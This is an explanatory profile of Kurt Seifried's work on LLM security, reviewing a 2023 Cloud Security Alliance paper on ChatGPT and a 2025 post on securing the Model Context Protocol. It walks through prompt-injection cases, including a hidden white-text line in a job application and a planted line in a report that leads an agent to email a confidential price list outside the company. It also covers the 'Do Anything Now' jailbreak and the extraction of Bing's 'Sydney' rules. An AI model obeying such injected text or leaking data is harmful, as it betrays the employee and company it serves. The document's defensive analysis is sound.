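# Kurt Seifried on the security risks of large language models in organizations

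## Who is Kurt Seifried, and what has he published on LLM security?

Kurt Seifried is an information security specialist and the Chief Innovation Officer of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on securing cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI). He has written about the risks organizations take on when they use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text or code in reply to a prompt, as the models behind ChatGPT do. His only confirmed publications on the subject are a 2023 paper on ChatGPT, written with several co-authors, and an August 2025 blog post that he wrote alone, on connecting AI models to company tools.

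### Career

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Kurt Seifried* page, he has worked in information security for more than two decades, starting with Windows and Linux and later moving to cloud computing and AI. The page doesn't mention blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, which was his official subject for several years. In July 2020 he signed a post on the Cloud Security Alliance blog as Chief Blockchain Officer. He opened the post with the definition of a tautology, followed by a circular claim that blockchains would mature fast because people were using them, and that people were using them because they were maturing fast.

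Seifried was still Chief Blockchain Officer and Director of Special Projects when he turned to chatbots, according to the page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023). His biography there runs from Windows and Linux to cloud "and now Blockchain". The current version replaces blockchain with AI and adds AI security and open source to his interests. By August 2025 he was signing as Chief Innovation Officer, and the Alliance's *CSA Staff* page still listed that title a year later. Both biographies are a few lines long and neither names an earlier employer, so they are at best a rough guide to his career.

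### The Cloud Security Alliance

Jim Reavis, the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, co-founded the organization in 2009. It produces research, training, professional certificates and catalogs of security controls, and runs a public registry where cloud and AI providers post assessments of their own security. Its users include enterprises, cloud and AI providers, auditors and standards bodies. Its Cloud Controls Matrix, which dates from 2010, lists security controls for cloud services, and the newer AI Controls Matrix does the same for AI systems. Much of this material is for people with a practical task, such as a security manager deciding whether a supplier's product is safe to buy.

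The CSA's large AI program came after Seifried's first paper on the subject. Mackie (2023), in *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Safety Effort*, reported the start of its AI Safety Initiative on December 12, 2023, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also took part. More than 1,500 experts had joined the initiative's four working groups, the most for any program in the CSA's history.

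In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, Seifried's employer, gave the mission of its charitable arm, the CSAI Foundation, as "Securing the Agentic Control Plane". Seifried had published a post with nearly the same title eight months earlier. He and the Alliance were clearly using similar language by then, but the match doesn't show who took the phrase from whom.

### Signed posts, joint papers and unsigned notes

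Among CSA texts, blog posts with Seifried's byline are the best evidence of what he thinks, because he is responsible for their wording. Even in these, he writes as an officer of the organization. The August 2025 post announces a new CSA service, and much of it uses "we." Readers can take it as his public position, keeping in mind that he is introducing his employer's product.

A paper by several authors is weaker evidence about any one of them. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) describes its research on its *CSA Research* page as "vendor-neutral and consensus driven", the work of experts who volunteer for its working groups. Usually, a group identifies a need and drafts a text, outsiders comment on it during a review period, and the CSA then publishes a numbered version. A sentence in the published version may have come from any member of the group or from a reviewer. In its advice on citation,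 the CSA says "Authorship is collective; CSA is the publisher" and asks readers not to credit a working group's paper to one person unless the paper's own page names that person as lead author.

The ChatGPT paper's page lists Seifried first of nine people under the heading "Acknowledgements" and does not say who wrote what. Four of the nine, including Seifried, have CSA job titles. One of the others is Vishwas Manral, who founded the security startup Precize. Seifried's first place may well mean that he led the work, but it is safer to assume only that he put his name to the paper's conclusions.

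The CSA publishes many unsigned research notes on its CSA Labs site, often labeled as written with AI help and not officially reviewed by the CSA. Some cover the same risks as Seifried's work, but nothing connects him to their wording, so they are not evidence of his views.

Working drafts, however, sometimes attach names to remarks. In about October 2024, a CSA group was planning a paper on AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps by using software tools. The group's scratchpad, *AI Autonomous Agents Brainstorming*, has one comment under Seifried's name. He noted that human approval is impossible in some settings because the actions happen too fast, and gave high-frequency trading as the example. This is a good point, because "keep a human in the loop" is a standard answer to worries about agents. But it is one line in a brainstorming document, and the CSA tells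 readers to treat drafts as drafts.

### His published work on AI

Two publications on AI carry his name beyond doubt:

- **August 2, 2023:** *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, a joint paper with nine credited contributors, on what the arrival of ChatGPT means for security.
- **August 20, 2025:** *Securing the Agentic AI Control Plane*, a signed post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which AI applications connect to tools and data.

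Seifried may have written others, but the index of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) blog lists only titles and dates, not authors. The CSA published twenty posts in the blog's AI category between October 28 and December 12, 2025 alone. Several posts from other periods have titles close to Seifried's subject, such as "The Data Security Risks of Adopting Copilot for Microsoft 365" (April 2024) and a piece on weak authentication in MCP (March 2026). The titles don't show whether he wrote them, and the blog mixes staff posts with guest articles and pieces that first appeared on the websites of security companies such as TrojAI and Schellman.

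Two posts are easy to credit to him by mistake. In January 2023, Jim Reavis wrote "Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity", the CSA's early reaction to the chatbot. Olivia Rempe wrote the CSA's May 2025 guide to the main security risks of LLM applications, which follows a well-known list from OWASP, a software security nonprofit.

Seifried's two publications are two years apart and deal with different products. In 2023, people at businesses typically used LLMs by typing into a chat window. By August 2025, he was writing about models that could send email and work in business systems.

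### How an LLM handles a prompt

The same few weaknesses run through both subjects. None of the everyday examples that follow comes from Seifried.

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application turns the prompt into a sequence of tokens. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. If an office worker pastes in meeting notes and asks for a summary, the request and the notes reach the model as one sequence, and the summary is the model's continuation of it. That sequence usually also includes earlier turns of the conversation and text the worker never sees, such as standing instructions from the company that operates the chatbot and perhaps documents the application has looked up.

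Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A program that stores customer records can send the database a fixed command and, separately, the customer's name, so the database treats the name as a name even if it is spelled like a command. An LLM has no such separate channel. Developers put markers around the operator's instructions and train models to give them priority over other text in the sequence. This helps a good deal, but the priority is a learned tendency that no mechanism in the model enforces, so text with the right wording elsewhere in the sequence can still override it. *Is Your LLM at Risk?*, an explainer from the security company Outpost24, puts the weakness mildly, saying that models "don't always reliably distinguish" trusted instructions from untrusted input.

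### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, defines it as an attack on applications built on top of LLMs. This definition is useful because the damage depends on what the application lets the model see and do.

For example, a recruiter might ask an AI assistant to rank fifty job applications. One applicant has added a line in white text on a white background saying that they are the strongest candidate and should be ranked first. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the application and may follow it.

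Sometimes the attacker is the user. In an early public case, a user's prompt got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal codename, "Sydney", and its rules for dealing with users. The recruiter's problem is harder because the hostile text is in material supplied by an honest user. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. Nate Lee, another contributor to *AI Autonomous Agents Brainstorming*, explained that a filter can spot a crude "ignore X and do Y instead" aimed at the operator's instructions. An attack is harder to catch when the request and the outside data are both in the user's part of the prompt, because the filter has to distinguish an attacker's instruction from a user's change of mind. Outpost24 notes that the OWASP list ranks prompt injection as the most critical risk for LLM applications.

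### Data leakage

Data leakage means that confidential information reaches people or systems that should not have it, and it can happen without an attacker. A post about a privacy tool on the Cloud Security Alliance blog feed gives the example of an employee who uploads a long PDF to an LLM for help with it, and the document turns out to be confidential. The provider's terms then determine how long it stores prompts, who may read them and whether it trains future models on them. Terms for business customers are often stricter than those for free accounts, so it matters a lot which account the employee used.

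A model can also leak information in its answers, as happened with Bing Chat's rules. An assistant that can search a company's files can leak a salary list this way if nobody has limited which files it may open for each employee.

### Unsafe generated code

LLMs write programs as well as prose, and a program can work and still be unsafe. For example, a marketing employee with no training in software might ask a model for an event sign-up form. The form collects and saves names, and it passes every test the employee thinks of. But the code inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can read or delete the whole guest list. Programmers have known about this mistake for decades, and it is common in the public code from which models learn. An experienced reviewer would probably catch it, but the marketing employee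 has no reason to look for it.

This way of working, in which the user describes a program and accepts what the model writes, is now called "vibe coding". Infosecurity Magazine reports attempts to make it safer, such as having one AI system review code that another has written. It advises security teams not to wait until such methods are proven and lists measures they can take now, drawing partly on the CSA's *Secure Vibe Coding Guide*.

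## What did his early work say about the security of chatbots like ChatGPT?

Seifried's early work on chatbots is one joint paper, *Security Implications of ChatGPT*. He and his co-authors recognized in 2023 that a prompt mixes instructions with data, and they doubted the defenses available at the time. They told companies to keep confidential material out of the public chatbot and users to verify its answers, but their measures for businesses don't include reviewing the code it writes.

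### Origins, dates and authors

On January 31, 2023, Reavis, the CSA's chief executive, proposed the white paper in *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity* (2023). He planned for it to cover four subjects: how attackers could use ChatGPT, how defenders could use it, how someone could attack it directly, and how businesses could use it securely. The finished paper covers all four. A security chief had shown Reavis some prompt injection attacks, which reminded him of SQL injection, an older attack that involves typing database commands into a form. For fun, Reavis also had ChatGPT write a first version of the paper.

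The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced the paper on April 24, 2023, at the RSA Conference, a security industry event in San Francisco, but its download page gives the release date as August 2, 2023. The Alliance doesn't explain the difference on either page. In the April announcement, it called the text a "release candidate", meaning a nearly finished version, so the August date may well belong to a later version. The paper was circulating before August, because the Alliance dates a Japanese translation June 20.

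A Chinese translation, *ChatGPT的安全影响* (Seifried, Heide and colleagues, 2023), followed in November. It is also marked as a candidate version. The Cloud Security Alliance says translations fall outside its research process, so small differences in wording may come from the translators.

The Chinese edition lists ten authors. The download page credits nine, omitting Lars Ruddigkeit, whose contact address is at Microsoft. Many of the examples use Microsoft products, though this doesn't make the advice wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance later called the work a "position paper", which is fair because it consists of examples and opinions, with no systematic tests.

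### How ChatGPT could help defenders

The Cloud Security Alliance listed more than a dozen ways defenders could use ChatGPT, most of which save a security team time. In one example, Seifried and colleagues asked ChatGPT about "T1059.001", a code that a monitoring system might report without explanation. ChatGPT correctly answered that the code comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques, and refers to the malicious use of PowerShell, a Windows tool for automating tasks. They then asked how to prevent such attacks and requested a link to the catalog entry so that a user could check the explanation.

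In another example, a phishing campaign has reached several employees, and nobody knows whose passwords the attackers have. ChatGPT produced a search for Microsoft 365 Defender, a security product, to find the last ten logins that recipients made within 30 minutes of getting the malicious email. It then rewrote the search in SQL for a company whose systems don't support Microsoft's query language. This could save minutes during an incident. But a search can run without errors and still miss logins, and the authors did not report testing this one.

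A longer example shows how much ChatGPT's advice depends on the follow-up questions. A beginner wanted to stop staff from uploading confidential documents to OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage. ChatGPT's first answer was that Purview, a Microsoft tool for classifying data, could not do this. The second gave steps for blocking uploads, but a beginner who followed them and stopped there would have blocked every file, confidential or not. The user had to ask about combining two products before ChatGPT suggested labeling sensitive documents with one and blocking the labeled documents with the other.

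The authors rated the effectiveness of five of the uses, and rated none of them high. They gave a medium rating to explaining patch notes, reading undocumented scripts, writing detection queries and helping with fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs to find faults). The fuzzing rating looks generous, because ChatGPT usually answered that it could not run such tests, and it could only suggest tools and inputs. The fifth use, writing scripts and translating them between programming languages, was rated low. In the example of this use, a script for collecting data on Linux flaws needed some adjustments before it worked.

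Seifried and his co-authors also expected models like these to become a standard part of vulnerability scanners. Finding software flaws has since become a major use of AI.

### How ChatGPT could help attackers

Seifried and colleagues described five ways in which attackers could use ChatGPT, and rated each one:

| Use | Likelihood | Impact | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the software behind a network service | High | Low | Medium |
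| Finding a first way in, such as a flaw in code | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Gathering information about a target | Low | Medium | Low |
| Writing phishing emails | High | Low | Medium |
| Producing malware that changes form to avoid detection | Medium | High | High |

An appendix defines "likelihood" in an unusual way, by the skill an attack requires. Likelihood is high if the attack takes no advanced knowledge or special tools, and low if it takes advanced knowledge and no public tools exist. Impact is how much the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A grid combines the two into the overall risk. The ratings are therefore informed opinions about how hard and how harmful each attack is, and are not based on counts of real incidents.

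Two of the ratings don't fit the authors' own examples. To show how attackers gather information, they asked Bing's chatbot in plain language for a list of banks in one US state, and then for the names of the banks' executives. Anyone can do that, so by the appendix's definition the likelihood should be high, and the grid would then raise the overall risk from low to high. They also rate the impact of phishing as low, yet the defenders' example above begins with a phishing campaign that may have exposed several employees' passwords.

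The advice on phishing is better than the rating. Bad spelling and grammar used to reveal many fraudulent emails, and a chatbot removes those clues. The authors recommended staff training, better email filters, strong authentication and checking a sender's identity before acting on a request. Most of this works whether a person or a machine wrote the email. Elsewhere they listed ways to recognize AI-written text, such as small inconsistencies and odd punctuation, but expected this to get harder as models improved.

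Their assessment of malware that changes form, which got the highest rating, relied on research by the security company CyberArk. They reasoned that a model can offer several methods for each step of an attack, so an attacker can combine them into many variants, each of which defenders have to detect. They added that OpenAI was making such requests harder to get through.

They put these fears in perspective by comparing them to the widespread alarm over the release of SATAN, an older network-scanning tool. SATAN never became a general menace, and scanning is now routine. Payment card industry rules require companies to scan their networks at least every quarter. The comparison is a useful check on panic, but it is limited because SATAN did one job, while their list has a chatbot helping at several stages of an attack.

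### How attackers could target ChatGPT itself

The paper's strongest reasoning is about prompt injection. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, a design called the von Neumann architecture, and attackers have long exploited it by getting machines to run data as a program. Seifried and colleagues recognized the same problem in prompts, which can contain both instructions and data.

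They described two defenses but were unsure how well either would work. An application can mark off the data, for example by formatting it as a block of code, but whoever controls the data can include the mark that ends the block and put new instructions after it. The application can also place the data last, after a statement that everything following is data and not instructions.

Their doubt was justified. Prompt injection ranks first on the OWASP list, which suggests that security specialists don't regard the problem as solved, though the ranking doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The same list includes a related risk, the leaking of an operator's hidden instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends keeping user input apart from those instructions, flagging suspicious input and running tests that try to extract the hidden text. Seifried and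 his co-authors had doubted the idea of separation, and the tests are a sensible addition because a company can use them to check whether its own separation holds.

The authors were less clear about who the attacker might be. They mostly imagined a malicious user typing into ChatGPT or a service built on it. Much of their discussion is about "Do Anything Now", a method in which users told the model to play a character with fewer restrictions. This is usually called jailbreaking, and its aim is to get text that the model's maker forbids. The authors saw it as an arms race between such users and the developers who write the filters.

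The paper doesn't mention indirect prompt injection, such as the hidden line in the job application. The remark about closing a block of code comes close, but the authors didn't develop it. Even their explanation of the term "prompt injection" comes from a reprinted chatbot answer.

They gave a lot of space to more familiar dangers. They went through a chat session step by step and pointed out where an attacker could interfere, either with a fake ChatGPT app or by intercepting and changing the conversation history, the question or the answer. They recommended encrypted connections, strong authentication and checking that the website is genuine. These are good precautions for any online service, but they don't stop prompt injection, because hostile text can arrive over a secure connection.

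The paper's list of future attacks has aged better. The English text is in OODA Loop's *The Cybersecurity Implications of ChatGPT and Enabling Secure Enterprise Use* (2023). The first attack listed is prompt injection that exposes internal systems, data sources and APIs, the interfaces programs use to work with one another. This attack requires a chatbot connected to a company's systems, the subject Seifried took up two years later.

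The other attacks on the list are:

- prompts that cause huge replies or endless loops, until the service runs out of tokens
- prompts that get a customer support chatbot to answer questions on other subjects
- prompts that produce defamatory text
- malicious material in a model's training data

On the last of these, the authors weren't sure anyone would ever be able to remove such material from a trained model, and noted that retraining could be expensive.

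### Advice for businesses

The fourth subject is the least finished, because the paper leaves detailed company policies to a follow-up. It offers six measures, which OODA Loop reprinted in full. Companies should write a usage policy and train staff in it, restrict access to authorized people, encrypt connections, monitor use, encourage staff to report problems, and keep up with AI security. Apart from the last, nearly all of these could apply to any online service.

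As part of the first measure, companies should use their "existing policy awareness and enforcement programs" to keep personal and other sensitive information out of AI tools. Seifried and colleagues gave two reasons. Malware on the user's computer, or an attacker on the connection, could intercept what the user types. And OpenAI had launched ChatGPT to learn from its users, not as a business product, and used the data mainly to improve its models.

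The second reason matters more because it applies even when nobody is attacking. It also led to a comparison of products. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, where a company could put the service on a private network, control who used it and encrypt stored data with its own keys. Microsoft kept prompts and answers for 30 days, and its engineers could look at them only to handle a support request or investigate misuse. These terms are from 2023 and may have changed.

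The weak point of this advice is its reliance on policy. A rule against entering confidential data works only if employees recognize such data, and the employee with the long PDF did not. "Enforcement programs" could include software that blocks such uploads, but the authors didn't name any here, although their OneDrive example is about this kind of blocking. They also didn't discuss an assistant that searches company files and shows an employee documents meant for someone else.

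In their conclusion, they added that people who rely on these tools might lose skills and that regulators needed to be involved. They cited Italy, where the data protection authority temporarily halted ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, over unlawful collection of personal data and the lack of an age check.

### Checking answers and code

The authors said users must verify everything they get from ChatGPT. The English slides from the Cloud Security Alliance compare the chatbot to an intern, "eager to assist but occasionally lacking domain-specific knowledge". ChatGPT's knowledge could be wrong or out of date. Its summaries could give too much weight to minor points, especially after a badly worded question, and it often got complex calculations wrong. These descriptions are of the models of early 2023, but the advice to treat ChatGPT as an aid and not a replacement doesn't depend on them.

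Seifried and colleagues did not always follow their own rule. They asked ChatGPT whether a web page of release notes mentioned any security problems, and printed its list of fixes without saying whether the list matched the page. The standard version of ChatGPT in early 2023 could not open web pages, so the list may have been a plausible guess.

In another example, ChatGPT reviewed a program for uploading files and said that it did not validate file names. A later answer, apparently about the same program, said that it checks file names against a list of permitted names before saving a file. The paper doesn't comment on the conflict.

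The clearest mistake is in the material on YARA, a tool that searches files for signs of malware. The material includes a ChatGPT template for a rule based on a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A note in ChatGPT's answer indicates that the rule searches for the fingerprint as text inside files, but a malicious file almost never contains its own fingerprint. An analyst who used the rule to look for a known piece of malware would probably find nothing and might conclude that the company's computers were clean.

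The paper has even less on checking generated code. The authors noted that ChatGPT sometimes left out a line that a script needed to load a library, so the script failed to run, which a user notices at once. Code that runs but is unsafe, like the marketing employee's sign-up form, is more dangerous, and they gave no direct warning about it. They came closest when they praised a filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that blocks insecure suggestions such as passwords written into the code. Such a filter is useful only because the model makes those suggestions. None of the six measures for businesses is to have someone review or test generated code before the company uses it. This was a gap even in 2023, and vibe coding has made it more serious.

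## What did he argue about connecting AI models to company tools?

In August 2025, Seifried argued that companies were bound to adopt the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and should put guardrails around it. His main concern was access, because an agent often works inside accounts that an employee has already logged in to. Events in 2026 support his urgency, but the best-known MCP flaw of that year came from the protocol's official software, while he had focused on servers that employees build for themselves.

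### How MCP works

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Before that, a developer who wanted an AI assistant to read a calendar and search a database usually had to write a separate connector for each. With a common standard, someone writes one MCP server for the calendar, and any application with an MCP client can use it.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant for the date of the next meeting with a supplier:

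1. The employee, or the IT department, has already added the calendar's MCP server to the application's settings.
2. The application's MCP client connects to the server and asks what tools it offers. The server returns a name and description for each tool, and the inputs it needs.
3. The application gives the model these descriptions along with the employee's question.
4. The model can't open the calendar itself. It writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and fills in the supplier's name.
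5. The client sends the call to the server, which searches the calendar and returns the result.
6. The application adds the result to the text in front of the model, which then answers or makes another call.

The model receives the tool descriptions and results as part of the same text as the employee's request. So a server's author can try to steer the model through a description, and anyone who can put text in the calendar can try to steer it through a result. The server acts with whatever login it has, and may run on the employee's computer or on another machine.

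### Speed, access and servers outside IT's view

Seifried (2025) began *Securing the Agentic AI Control Plane* by describing how quickly MCP was adopted. Its core specification and first working version took just over a week to develop, and it was released publicly a few months later. Within eight months there were more than 70 public clients, including nearly every major AI coding application, and over 16,000 visible servers. Many more servers were running inside organizations.

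These numbers show how much MCP software existed, but they are weak evidence of how much people used it. Anyone can publish a server in an afternoon, so the 16,000 may include many that nobody has ever connected to. The clients are better evidence, because a popular coding application already has users when it adds MCP support.

Seifried's next point was that a programmer has to tell ordinary software exactly which tool to call and how, while an agent can turn a broad instruction, such as "summarize this report and send an email to the right people", into specific calls. He wrote that the agent uses MCP to do this. Strictly, the model chooses the calls, and MCP describes the tools and carries the messages, so even a perfectly secure protocol would deliver a badly chosen call.

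The most useful part of the post is its warning that many AI tools inherit a user's browser sessions or OAuth access (OAuth is a standard that lets an application use an account without knowing its password). The agent can then act as the user "with full credentials, MFA and all". MFA, or multi-factor authentication, asks for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, so it doesn't stop an agent that takes over a session that is already open. The warning fits browser sessions better than OAuth, which can restrict an application to certain actions, such as reading a calendar without changing it, but only if someone has chosen narrow permissions.

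Seifried also warned that people could build and run MCP servers without realizing they were doing IT work. These servers may be outside the IT department's usual boundaries, and the employees behind them are often just trying to get their jobs done. He said the CSA itself had built several servers and desktop extensions using "nothing more than prompts".

He offered this as a sign of how accessible MCP had become, and didn't discuss whether such code is safe. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MCP Server Audit* (2025), the documentation for one of the tools he was announcing, does warn that AI-generated code "often has security holes" and that many of the new servers are poorly built and potentially dangerous. The 2023 paper had also neglected unsafe generated code, and by 2025 such code could have access to a company's email.

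The post never names prompt injection or data leakage. Readers learn that agents can have a great deal of access, but not how an outsider might use it.

### A hidden instruction in the report

Seifried's example of the report and the email can show the missing step. The extension below is an illustration and is not his.

An employee receives a market report from an outside consultant and gives the agent the instruction quoted above. The application has two MCP servers, one that reads files on the company's shared drive and one that sends email from the employee's account. The agent calls the first server to open the report, writes a summary, picks recipients and calls the second server to email them the summary.

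Suppose the report contains a hidden line, like the one in the job application, saying that the summary also requires the company's current price list and that a copy should go to an address outside the company. If the model follows it, the agent makes two extra calls, one to open the price list and one to email it. Both calls are valid, and MFA doesn't stop them because the employee passed that check in the morning. The mail system records an ordinary message from an ordinary account.

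The damage depends on what the file server lets the agent open and where the email server lets it send information. If the agent can open only the report, the price list is safe. If the email server blocks outside addresses until the employee confirms them, the price list doesn't leave the company. The limit on sending protects more in this case, because it also covers the report and anything else already in the conversation.

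Either limit has to be built into the server or the systems behind it. If the agent's instructions merely forbid emailing outsiders, the agent may follow the hidden line instead, since both are just text to it. Asking the employee to confirm is practical here, since an email can wait a few seconds. Seifried's 2024 remark about actions too fast for human approval applies to trading systems, not to this kind of office work.

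Mogull (2025), in *MCP Can Be RCE for You and Me*, noted that an LLM connected through MCP has only its user's permissions and "can do no more damage than the user". RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's machine. Mogull is right that this limits the damage, but a user's permissions can still allow a lot of it. The employee in the example is allowed to open the price list and email outsiders, and needs to do both at work, but the agent needed much less access for this task.

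Even without an attacker, the agent in this example could send a confidential summary to the wrong person, because the employee said "the right people" and the agent has to guess who they are.

### CGI-BIN, spreadsheets and the early cloud

Seifried compared MCP to three older technologies. The first was CGI-BIN, which let early websites call external programs. He used the comparison only to explain what MCP is for, and he pointed out the main difference, which is that an agent decides for itself which calls to make. The two are closely similar technically, and the comparison also supports his case for security. CGI programs took input from strangers on the internet, and attackers exploited them for years. In 2014, the Shellshock flaw in Bash, a widely used command program, let attackers run commands on many web servers through CGI.

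Seifried wrote that spreadsheets "democratized data modeling" and that MCP does the same for AI-driven workflows. The comparison describes MCP's appeal well, but spreadsheets also show what can happen when important work moves into files that nobody reviews. After its huge trading loss in 2012, JPMorgan found that one of its risk models had run on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, and that a formula in it was wrong. AI agents add a further risk because they can act on their own mistakes, while a bad spreadsheet usually does harm only when a person acts on it.

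The most helpful comparison for a manager is with early cloud use, when employees signed up for cloud services because the official tools were slow or missing. Banning the services didn't remove the need. Mogull made nearly the same argument, and dislikes the term "shadow IT" for tools that people adopt to get their work done. He made an exception for MCP servers, because they can connect a web-hosted LLM directly to a company's internal applications. They can also be harder to notice than a cloud subscription, which produces a bill.

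Seifried concluded that adoption was "inevitable because the value is too significant to ignore". His evidence supports a weaker claim, that MCP was spreading quickly and many companies would have it before they had rules for it. It doesn't show that every company has to connect every system. He seems to have accepted this, because he then said each organization should decide how much freedom to give employees, based on its industry and culture.

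### The MCP Security Resource Center

The post announced a public collection of guidance and software, the MCP Security Resource Center:

| Resource | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Top 10 MCP Server Security Risks | Guidance on the programs that offer tools and data |
| Top 10 MCP Client Security Risks | Guidance on the application's side |
| MCP Security Baseline | Planned; version 0.1 was "coming soon" |
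| mcpserver-finder | Finds MCP servers |
| mcpserver-audit | Checks a server's code for security flaws |
| mcpserver-builder | Helps fix flaws and build safer servers |
| mcpserver-operator | Helps deploy and run servers safely |
| audit-db | Public audit results |
| vulnerability-db | Public notices of known flaws |

Seifried said the guidance was mapped to the CSA's existing catalogs of controls, which helps companies that already use them. OWASP has a separate top ten for MCP, so a team that refers to "the MCP top ten" should say whose list it means.

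The audit tool's documentation lists the main threats a reviewer should look for, starting with direct and indirect prompt injection. It also lists data exfiltration, which is the theft of information, as in the price list example, and token theft. In token theft, an attacker steals the digital key that a server keeps after a user logs in, which can let the attacker act as that user without a password.

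In the fourth, the "confused deputy", a program with a lot of authority does something for a person who lacks the authority to do it. Suppose a personnel server uses one powerful login for everybody. If a junior employee asks the assistant for a colleague's salary, the server looks it up because the login has access to it. The remedy is for the server to check what that employee is allowed to see.

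A security team would start by finding out which MCP servers its employees have. Mogull explained that this is feasible because an application can use an MCP server only if someone has registered it, and for local servers the entry is in a settings file at a known location. The team can search employees' computers for these files, then audit the servers it finds, fix or remove the bad ones, and restrict what the rest may do.

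According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the user runs the audit by opening the material in Claude Desktop or another AI application and asking it to follow the project's written procedure. The AI assistant reads and analyzes the code, rates each flaw from low to critical, and links it to a standard category of software weakness. The team can then send its findings to the two public databases.

This makes an audit possible for people who can't read code, but they should be careful with a clean result. An attacker may have written the code the assistant reads, and could include a comment saying that the dangerous part is harmless. The method also needs the source code, which the operator of a remote commercial server may not provide. The documentation promises broad coverage, but the ready-made checks at that stage were only for credentials and network security, and it invited volunteers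 to write the others.

Seifried described the center as "living code" and "not theory". That was a little generous for the audit tool, which its own documentation describes mainly as an adviser and tutor, with enough working functions to be useful. The project's public record begins on July 14, 2025, five weeks before the post. By September 23 it had one star, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, but two months is too short to judge a project, and stars are a poor measure of use. In November 2025, Mogull recommended the center to security chiefs and named Seifried as its maintainer.

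### How the argument looks in 2026

MCP kept spreading after the post. By November 2025, Mogull was hearing from security leaders with "huge concerns" about the number of MCP servers inside their companies. Developers were creating many of them on their own computers to connect to internal applications, and major platforms such as Google and Microsoft Office had ready-made ones. Seifried had described a very similar situation three months earlier.

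The most serious challenge to his account came in April 2026, when OX Security, in its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, traced four kinds of attack to a single cause in Anthropic's official MCP software kit, which developers build into their own products. The problem is that applications start local servers by running a command from their settings. If a product on the public internet lets outsiders change that command, they can make the machine run one of their own.

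The newsletter bdtechtalks reported in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the affected software had more than 150 million downloads and that over 200,000 public servers were potentially exposed. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. They also got past the security checks of nine out of eleven major MCP marketplaces, where users find servers.

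Anthropic maintained that the software worked as designed, and bdtechtalks wrote that the flaw mostly remained because it was a "feature not a bug". Anthropic's position has some merit, because an application has to run a command to start a local program, and the application's developer is best placed to control who can edit that command. But when many developers make the same mistake with the same kit, a safer default in the kit would protect more people than warning each developer.

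The disclosure supports Seifried's general point that security had to keep pace with MCP, but it fits his particular concerns less well. He had written about employees who build servers without knowing the risks, but here professional developers had built vulnerable products with official software. The permissions in the email example wouldn't be enough, because an attacker who can run commands on the machine can bypass the email tool and its limits. The company also needs to isolate the application from the rest of its systems.

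Sunil Gentyala has criticized MCP more sharply than Seifried did, particularly its authentication, which is how a server verifies who is calling it. Seifried presented inherited logins as one of several "considerations" for companies. He also wrote that the CSA's role was "not to prescribe a single model", because some organizations would see mainly regulatory problems in MCP and others mainly opportunities.

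That is reasonable for a question like how many employees may build their own servers, which a bank and a design studio can sensibly answer differently. It is less convincing for authentication, because neither benefits from a server that accepts requests from unknown users. The baseline could have settled this by setting a minimum for everyone and leaving the rest to each company, but it was still only planned when Seifried wrote the post.

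The Cloud Security Alliance later moved toward a more active role, saying in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) that "guidance alone is not enough" for agents and that it needed to help operate the systems that make them trustworthy.

Seifried expected MCP to be only the beginning. He named Google's A2A, IBM's ACP and the decentralized ANP, three other protocols for how agents find and work with one another. He expected identity and payments to come next, as agents started to log in and buy things for their users. He called all the infrastructure that governs these connections the "agentic AI control plane." The term is useful because it draws attention to the connections as well as the model, but he didn't say which part of the control plane should stop a harmful action.

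### What else he has signed since

Other writers covered similar subjects in several later posts on the CSA blog. Besides the November 2025 post on MCP, Mogull, the CSA's chief analyst, wrote *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* (2026) and *Downwind of the Labs* (2026). Samuel Romanov, a security consultant, wrote *The Ghost in the Machine is a Compulsive Liar* (2025).

In *SecID* (2026), a set of slides he signed in April, Seifried presented a CSA service that he called "a phone book for security knowledge". Information about one software flaw may be spread over several databases, and SecID gives each entry a standard label and tells the user where to find it. The slides show how Seifried uses MCP himself, though they are not about the risks of LLMs. People can use SecID through a website, programs through an ordinary interface, and AI agents through an MCP server with three lookup tools.

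This kind of server is fairly safe by the logic of the email example, because it provides reference information and doesn't need a login to anyone's email or files. Seifried's claim that with it "every AI assistant becomes security-aware" is too strong, since an assistant that can look up a flaw may still misjudge it.

Version 1.0 mostly points an agent to information. Version 2.0 needs more care because it is supposed to deliver the information itself, including saved copies of tweets and blog posts, and AI-written summaries of Reddit discussions about software flaws. Strangers write this material, and some of it could contain instructions for the agent that reads it. The slides set out rules for copyright and for sources that might disappear, but none for hidden instructions.
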